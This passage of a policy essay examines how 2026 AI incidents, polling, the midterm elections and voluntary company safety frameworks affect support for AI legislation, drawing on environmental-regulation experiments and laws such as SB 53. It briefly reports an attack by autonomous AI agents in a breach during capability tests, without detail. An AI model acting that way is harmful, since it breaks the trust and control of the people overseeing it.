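Measuring the incidents' effect on public opinion requires answers to the same question from before and after July, and two pollsters provide something close to this. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from its 30 March poll. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it first asked in March.

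The three-point increase in the Reuters/Ipsos series may be chance. The September poll sampled 1,277 adults, and if the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points. Both polls were also taken after the breach, so they cannot show whether opinion changed from before it. Neither series suggests a large shift.

Other polls used different questions, so they give only a rough picture.

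| Pollster and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 | 72% preferred to slow AI development, 8% to speed it up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 8 in 10 favoured careful development, 2 in 10 rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 | 73% put safe and responsible development first, 23% staying ahead of other countries |
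| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 | 55% thought slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), which reports a survey commissioned by an organisation that favours caution about AI. The AP-NORC results come from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Most Americans appear to have already wanted AI companies to be careful three years before the breach. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* also reports that the share who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points in the two years before December 2025.

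The incidents could still have made people care more about an opinion they already held. A voter who has favoured caution since 2023 may start asking candidates about it in 2026. These polls did not measure that directly. About 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but that figure reflects interest in what the companies' leaders said as well as in the accidents.

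Support is broader for required safeguards than for stopping AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, since most thought the country needed it to compete. Quinnipiac may have found more support for stopping partly because its question described a stop that would last only until safety can be evaluated. Some of that support could therefore disappear after a reassuring evaluation, even if the evaluation didn't deserve that much trust.

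In a Quinnipiac poll two months after the breach, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The attack by autonomous agents was widely reported, but it did not make such agents the public's main worry.

### What the election decided

The Democrats' victory is weak evidence that voters were reacting to the incidents. The Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* lists high prices, the Iran war and corruption as voters' main frustrations. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

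Where AI did matter, the issue was usually data centres. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) describes local worries about electricity, water and household costs. Gina Hinojosa became governor of Texas after calling for a halt to new data centres until the state had stricter rules for them. Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the journalist Casey Newton.

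Technical safeguards don't reduce a data centre's water use, so better safeguards are unlikely to weaken this opposition. People can want to slow AI for reasons that progress in AI safety doesn't address. But such opposition is an imprecise way to slow AI. Newton points out that companies can build elsewhere, and Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expect heavy spending on AI in 2027.

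The election did change who makes the decisions. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 250 or more representatives and 56 senators. Even if every Democrat backed a bill, overriding a veto would take up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer he had "total veto power" but was willing to work with Democrats who had good ideas. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer predicts that Congress will pass a bill on the most advanced models in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

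### Accidents, statements and tests

Wiblin believes that the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. If so, the incidents affected political will much more than they affected the polls. This is plausible because legislators follow such events more closely than most voters do. But Wiblin is an advocate and offers no count of votes before and after the breach.

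One of his two events was a public warning rather than an accident. Coxon gave up a job to say that AI might kill everyone, and his colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slower pace in the same month. We can't easily separate the effect of these statements from that of the incidents, and the breach may have prompted some of the statements. If people inside AI companies can raise political will by describing dangers they have seen, it depends less on public accidents than Kulveit assumes.

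Both the Hugging Face breach and the incidents Anthropic disclosed occurred during tests of what models could do. Testers sometimes switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter, to measure a model's full ability. Better product safeguards would not have prevented incidents like these, although safer testing would have. Evaluations, which are a form of technical safety work, helped produce the year's most effective warnings.

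OpenAI then tightened its security, which makes a repeat less likely. Wiblin expects it will take another demonstration at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. On his account, the repairs may have removed some of the political pressure the breach could have led to. So far, the incidents have led to short pauses and many proposals but no binding limit on AI development. If another breach would lower the risk of catastrophe only slightly, even a modest direct benefit from preventing it is enough to justify the repairs, as the example in Kulveit's section shows.

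### When disasters lead to laws

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines how disasters affect legislation. It defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm in future, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. A near miss inside an AI company does not meet the last condition, because the company knows first and can choose how to present it. Compulsory reporting would give the company less time to do so.

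Birkland found that a focusing event can draw attention to a problem without producing a law. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for federal earthquake programmes, but hurricanes had no comparable group and led to less policy debate. ControlAI's bill was an attempt to prepare for such an event, and Wiblin also wants people to draft good AI legislation before the next shock.

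The response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill is encouraging for people who do technical work. Congress had been arguing about liability for spills for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The accident created pressure to act, and Congress had a safeguard it could require, because shipbuilders already knew how to make double hulls. The Oil Pollution Act, which required them on new tankers, followed in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. December 2027 will be 17 months after the Hugging Face breach, so it is too early to conclude from the lack of a federal law that the incidents of 2026 had no effect.

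## Voluntary safeguards and the demand for law

Congress could require double hulls on oil tankers in 1990 because shipbuilders already knew how to make them. Similarly, an AI safeguard can become a legal requirement once developers have adopted it voluntarily. But voluntary adoption can also make a law seem unnecessary. If every developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a legislator may not think a law requiring those tests is worth the time and votes needed to pass it.

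Neither outcome depends on whether the safeguard works, because a voluntary programme can change people's minds as soon as companies announce it.

### How voluntary programmes affect support for strict laws

The most direct evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether companies can weaken support for strict regulation by voluntarily adopting milder measures.

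Respondents first read a short case for and against a strict law and said whether they supported it. They then imagined that companies had voluntarily agreed to a lesser measure, and said again whether they supported the law. The measure was either ambitious or modest, and either all or half of the companies in the industry had agreed to it. A final question changed the share of companies but kept the measure the same. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the wording for all six issues.

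| Proposed law | Ambitious voluntary measure | Modest voluntary measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling bluefin tuna | No fishing in 40% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 20% |
| All new cars to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 50 miles per gallon | 40 miles per gallon |
| Ban on genetically modified foods | Labels from 2014 | Labels from 2020 |
| Ban on neonicotinoid insecticides, which may harm bees | Free training for farmers, and no sales for crops that attract bees | Free training only |
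| Ban on plastic food and drink containers | 70% recycled content | 30% recycled content |
| Ban on wind turbines where birds are at risk | 60% fewer bird deaths | 25% fewer bird deaths |

Malhotra and colleagues measured support on a scale from 0 to 100. The next table shows how much it changed among activists and officials, who each answered questions on three issues. The ranges cover the results for all three.

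| Group | Respondents | All companies, ambitious | All companies, modest | Half the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, 2013 | 2,374 | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
| People who had signed a climate petition, 2014 | 1,722 | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| Government officials, 2015 | 923 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

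Support for strict laws fell more among the activists than among the officials, which is surprising because committed environmentalists might be expected to distrust companies' promises. Support also fell in a sample of 1,708 American adults. They reacted more strongly when a programme covered the whole industry, but reacted similarly to ambitious and modest measures. In 2018 the researchers found the same pattern in two more experiments on the public, about insecticides and tuna, each with about 2,000 people.

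Another experiment looked more closely at how many companies have to join. In October 2016, 608 officials considered programmes with five levels of participation.

| Share of companies that join | Change in support, on the 0 to 100 scale | Change in the share of officials who support the law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 to −4 | −2 points |
| 55% | −1 to −2 | +1 point |
| 75% | −4 to −5 | −3 points |
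| 95% | −7 to −11 | −6 points |
| 100% | −12 to −16 | −11 points |

Raising participation from 95% to 100% of companies lowered support by an average of about five points on the scale, roughly as much as the increase from 50% to 95%. A single company's refusal to join may therefore help a lot to keep a law on the political agenda.

The working paper *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) described the effect as appearing "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. The published abstract more cautiously describes it as strongest when all of them joined. This fits the data better, because support had already fallen somewhat at 75% participation. Audubon affiliates who considered a half-industry programme before an industry-wide one also lowered their support by four to six points, more than the table suggests.

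These shifts can decide a political contest. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, the side in favour of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That share fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted an ambitious measure and to 16% when it adopted a modest one. He infers that industry-wide greenwashing, meaning environmental promises that look better than they are, may work. He also suggests that outside auditors check what companies do and tell the public.

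The experiments probably overstate the effect of a real announcement. Respondents had to assume that companies would do what they had agreed to, and heard from no critics who doubted it. Asking people the same question twice might also encourage them to change their answers, although the 2018 experiments checked for this and found little sign of it. Only 9% of the officials invited in 2015 and 6% of those invited in 2016 completed the survey. Most of them worked in local government, which does not decide whether bluefin tuna can be sold in the United States.

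A fall in support for regulation may also be justified, for instance if wind companies do prevent 60% of bird deaths. The public's failure to distinguish modest measures from ambitious ones is more worrying. People who react the same way to a 25% reduction in deaths as to a 60% reduction are likely to be wrongly reassured when companies do the minimum.

### Why a company's example can raise support

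In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that a company's announcement of a voluntary change can increase public support for laws that would make the same practice compulsory, but that the effect depends on people's political orientation. The American Bar Foundation's project description, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives the example of McDonald's deciding to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Customers might then think that the market was solving the problem, or the decision might persuade them that cages are a problem and that the government should ban them.

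The experiments asked about different kinds of law, which helps reconcile their findings. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary measure, such as a ban on genetically modified food after companies had agreed to label it. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that required what companies were already doing. People could easily become more favourable to compulsory labels because they have learned that labels are practical, and less favourable to a ban because they think labels are enough.

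Awareness may matter too. An announcement by McDonald's can draw attention to a problem that many customers had never considered. In the environmental experiments, respondents had read about the problem before they first gave an opinion, so the voluntary programme had little chance to raise their awareness. The level of participation could also explain some of the difference. When one restaurant chain changes the eggs it buys, a law still has the obvious purpose of making its competitors do the same.

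Both results could therefore hold for AI at once. A safeguard adopted by one company might increase support for requiring it everywhere, while the same safeguard adopted across the whole industry might reduce support for slowing development. However, this is extrapolated from results on eggs, tuna and turbines, and no published survey experiment appears to have tested the same questions for AI.

Such an experiment would have to vary how many developers adopt a safeguard, how effective it is, and whether the proposed law would require the safeguard or impose a pause. It would also have to test whether people believe the companies. Ordinary people can't judge AI safeguards for themselves the way they can judge voluntary measures on plastic packaging. This could make them either more trusting or more suspicious.

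Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a national referendum in Switzerland and, as its title indicates, supports the view that voluntary action can weaken the demand for law. There too, voters were considering binding rules that would have gone beyond voluntary codes.

### How the threat of a law produces self-regulation

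The experiments treat a voluntary programme as given, but companies choose when to start one. Dana and Nadler note that earlier research mostly considered how profit-maximising companies behave, not how they affect voters. In one model they cite, by the economists Egorov and Harstad, a company decides when to regulate itself, activists decide when to organise a boycott, and a regulator decides when to impose a rule.

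In a simplified example with invented figures, a law would cost a company $60 million more than a voluntary measure that would satisfy the regulator. The company saves $5 million for each year it delays the measure. It will act now if the chance of a law in the coming year is more than one in twelve, because the expected loss from waiting then exceeds the saving.

The regulator also has a reason to wait. Suppose that passing and enforcing the law would cost the government $30 million, and that each year without any safeguard causes $10 million in harm. If the chance that the company will act within the year is more than one in three, waiting is cheaper. But a company that knows the regulator will wait has no reason to act. If each side acts with exactly the probability that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting, the company does nothing in a given year with probability 2/3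 and the regulator with probability 11/12. The chance that the year passes with neither a law nor a voluntary measure is then 2/3 × 11/12, or about 61%.

The possibility of self-regulation thus saves the government the cost of making and enforcing a rule, but it also causes delay. Egorov and Harstad's model has the same result. In their model, boycotts make self-regulation more likely if there is no regulator, but make public regulation more likely instead if there is one. The option to self-regulate harms the company when there is no regulator, presumably because activists then have something to demand. It benefits the company when there is a regulator, because the company can use a cheap measure to avoid an expensive law.

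This implies that voluntary safeguards depend partly on political will. A company that sees no prospect of a law has less reason to adopt them. Anthropic's decision to weaken its policy in February 2026 is consistent with this, since the US government was showing little interest in AI safety at the time. But the company had other reasons, and one case isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

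Companies may also regulate themselves because they want a law. Dana and Nadler mention Denicolò's theory that some companies adopt stricter and more expensive measures than the law requires in order to trigger tougher regulation, which raises their rivals' costs. This may partly explain DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. A developer's motive is therefore hard to infer from its safeguards, because companies may adopt the same measure either to prevent a law or to bring one about.

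### How company frameworks became law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to have voluntary safety frameworks. The practice then became law in two ways.

In the European Union, the law came first and company practice supplied the details. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but leaves open much of how they should do so. Under the more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and assess each model against it. Signing is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, which would have left a gap in a purely voluntary programme, but the Act still applied to it.

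In California, major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the bill's findings, the legislature cited this practice as a reason for a law, because not every developer reported consistently or fully enough. A legislator could have used the same facts to argue that no law was necessary.

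SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Comparing these duties with OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates the law, shows what the law changed.

| Subject | What OpenAI had already promised | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities | An explanation of how the developer sets and assesses its own thresholds |
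| Safeguards | Strong safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | An explanation of how the developer applies safeguards, with none specified |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | An account of internal governance, with the decision left to the company |
| Outside testing | Use of outside evaluators when OpenAI thinks it worthwhile | An account of how far the developer uses outside evaluators, with no duty to use any |
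| Serious incidents | No deadline for telling a public authority | A report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Changes to the policy | Allowed, including when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Allowed, but the developer must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| Failure to comply | Damage to OpenAI's reputation | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

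OpenAI's promises about thresholds and safeguards are more specific than SB 53's requirements. The law mainly adds deadlines, penalties and whistleblower protections. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a company's reassurances somewhat more credible.

SB 53's weak point is that a developer can rewrite the promises the law enforces. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but SB 53 would permit such a change if the developer published it with an explanation. A developer can also leave its boldest commitments out of the document the law covers. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its scaling policy voluntary. Companies may also become more reluctant to make ambitious promises once breaking them carries a penalty.

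New York legislators tried to go further with the RAISE Act. The version they passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than the one in SB 53.

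Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53 by adding independent audits, which California's legislators had included in a draft but removed before passing the bill. Malhotra suggested outside checks of this kind. But if an auditor checks a developer only against the developer's own framework, a developer with a weak framework will pass easily.

These laws are good evidence that voluntary practice can become a template for legislation, but they do not prove that it raised political will. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, a year before SB 53, so legislators already wanted to regulate. The voluntary frameworks seem to have affected which bill a governor would sign. They may also have lowered legislators' ambitions, since the part of the RAISE Act that went furthest beyond company practice was dropped. The audits in Illinois are a counterexample,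 but a modest one because some developers had already used outside evaluators.

None of these laws limits how fast anyone may develop AI. They can delay a release slightly, since developers have to write reports and assess risks, but the largest developers already did most of this. The European code comes closest to a limit. A signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable has to take measures to reduce it, which may include withholding the model, but signatories set their own criteria for what is acceptable. The political will behind these laws was to require safeguards, mostly ones that companies had already chosen.

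### Governments that chose to wait

Some governments have treated voluntary action as a reason not to legislate. In February 2024, responding to a public consultation on AI regulation, the British government said it would consider a law only if it was not confident that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and also concluded that existing legal powers were insufficient.

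This closely resembles the condition in the environmental experiments. By the government's reasoning, effective voluntary action by the whole industry would have removed the case for a law, and a developer's refusal to take part would have strengthened it. The government changed in July 2024, but more than two years later a parliamentary committee was still asking for an AI Bill, so the delay had causes besides the 2024 policy.

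France, Germany and Italy made a similar proposal in November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In a joint paper, they recommended "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, with no penalties at first. The final Act still imposed binding duties. The three governments were also worried about innovation, and France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, so self-regulation may have been more a convenient alternative than the reason for their position.

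Seven companies made voluntary commitments on safety testing and security at the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. According to the text, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. By the midterm elections of 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. The commitments may have made one seem less urgent, but disagreement between the parties and fear of competition with China would also explain the delay.

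Public statements are also an imperfect guide to motives. An official who opposes regulation for economic reasons has an incentive to cite voluntary safeguards, because citing them makes inaction sound responsible. An official who is reassured by the safeguards may turn to other subjects and never mention AI.

### The White House accord and its missing companies

The most prominent voluntary programme is now the accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies would face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

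Whether the accord covers nearly all the industry depends on what counts as the industry. Amazon and Microsoft both joined the 2023 commitments and train their own models, but neither is among the six. If the industry means these eight American companies, participation is 75%. At that level, the officials in the 2016 experiment lowered their support for a strict law by only four or five points on the scale. If people think of the six as the whole industry, the reduction could be about 12 to 16 points. If they include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, the accord is far from universal.

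Most people will not make such a count. They are likely to recognise several signatories and see the president standing beside their chief executives, so the accord may look more complete than it is. Legislators and their staff are more likely to notice who is missing. The accord might therefore reassure the public more than it reassures Congress.

Large developers already have most of what the internal controls and board committee require, and an external auditor's value depends on what the auditor may see and publish. If the experiments are a guide, this weakness will barely reduce how much the accord reassures the public, as long as people think the whole industry has joined.

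The accord's effect may also be smaller than the effect in the experiments. It followed a summer of incidents in which companies' own precautions failed, so people may not assume that the signatories will keep their word. Trump's role could also split opinion along party lines. Democrats will control Congress, and those who distrust him may give the accord little credit. The available September polls do not show whether the accord changed anyone's mind, because none compared people who had heard of it with people who had not.

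The timing is consistent with companies trying to forestall a law, since the signing came five weeks before an election in which Democrats were expected to do well. However, Anthropic had already asked for compulsory testing, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month. Companies that want a national law would gain little from an accord that prevented one, though they might hope it would shape the law.

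### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

An accord between AI companies and the president can't stop California, New York and Illinois from passing stricter laws. Federal pre-emption would prevent this by overriding state laws on the same subject.

Congress has already tried pre-emption without giving anything in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override state laws by itself.

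Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would accept federal rules in exchange for states losing the power to set their own. Developers can reasonably argue that fifty different sets of requirements would cost more to follow than one, and might add paperwork without adding safety. A federal law would also cover every developer in the country, and Congress has better access to classified information about dangerous capabilities than a state legislature does.

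Whether the exchange makes people safer depends on what the federal rules contain. If they only repeated SB 53, they would add little, because the largest American developers already have to comply with it, and states would lose the ability to go further, as Illinois did with audits. If they included something like the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend dangerous development, they would add a safeguard that no state has provided. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states add to it, but companies would then get much less from the exchange.

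In such an exchange, a company's safety framework could become both a template for law and a reason not to pass a stronger one. Legislators would require existing practice nationally and bar states from requiring more. A federal law would also achieve full participation, which voluntary programmes rarely do. If voters and officials respond more to full participation than to what the rules require, a weak federal law could reduce support for stricter rules, including a slowdown, more than the accord does. This is only a plausible inference, because the experiments tested voluntary programmes and not weak laws.

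State laws became somewhat more demanding from SB 53 to SB 315, as legislators learned from one another and from what developers could manage. If Congress pre-empts these laws now, the practices of 2025 and 2026 could become the national ceiling, even if more capable models later make them inadequate. Supporters of regulation could reduce this risk by asking for an expiry date on the pre-emption, so that Congress would have to revisit the rules or let the states regulate again.
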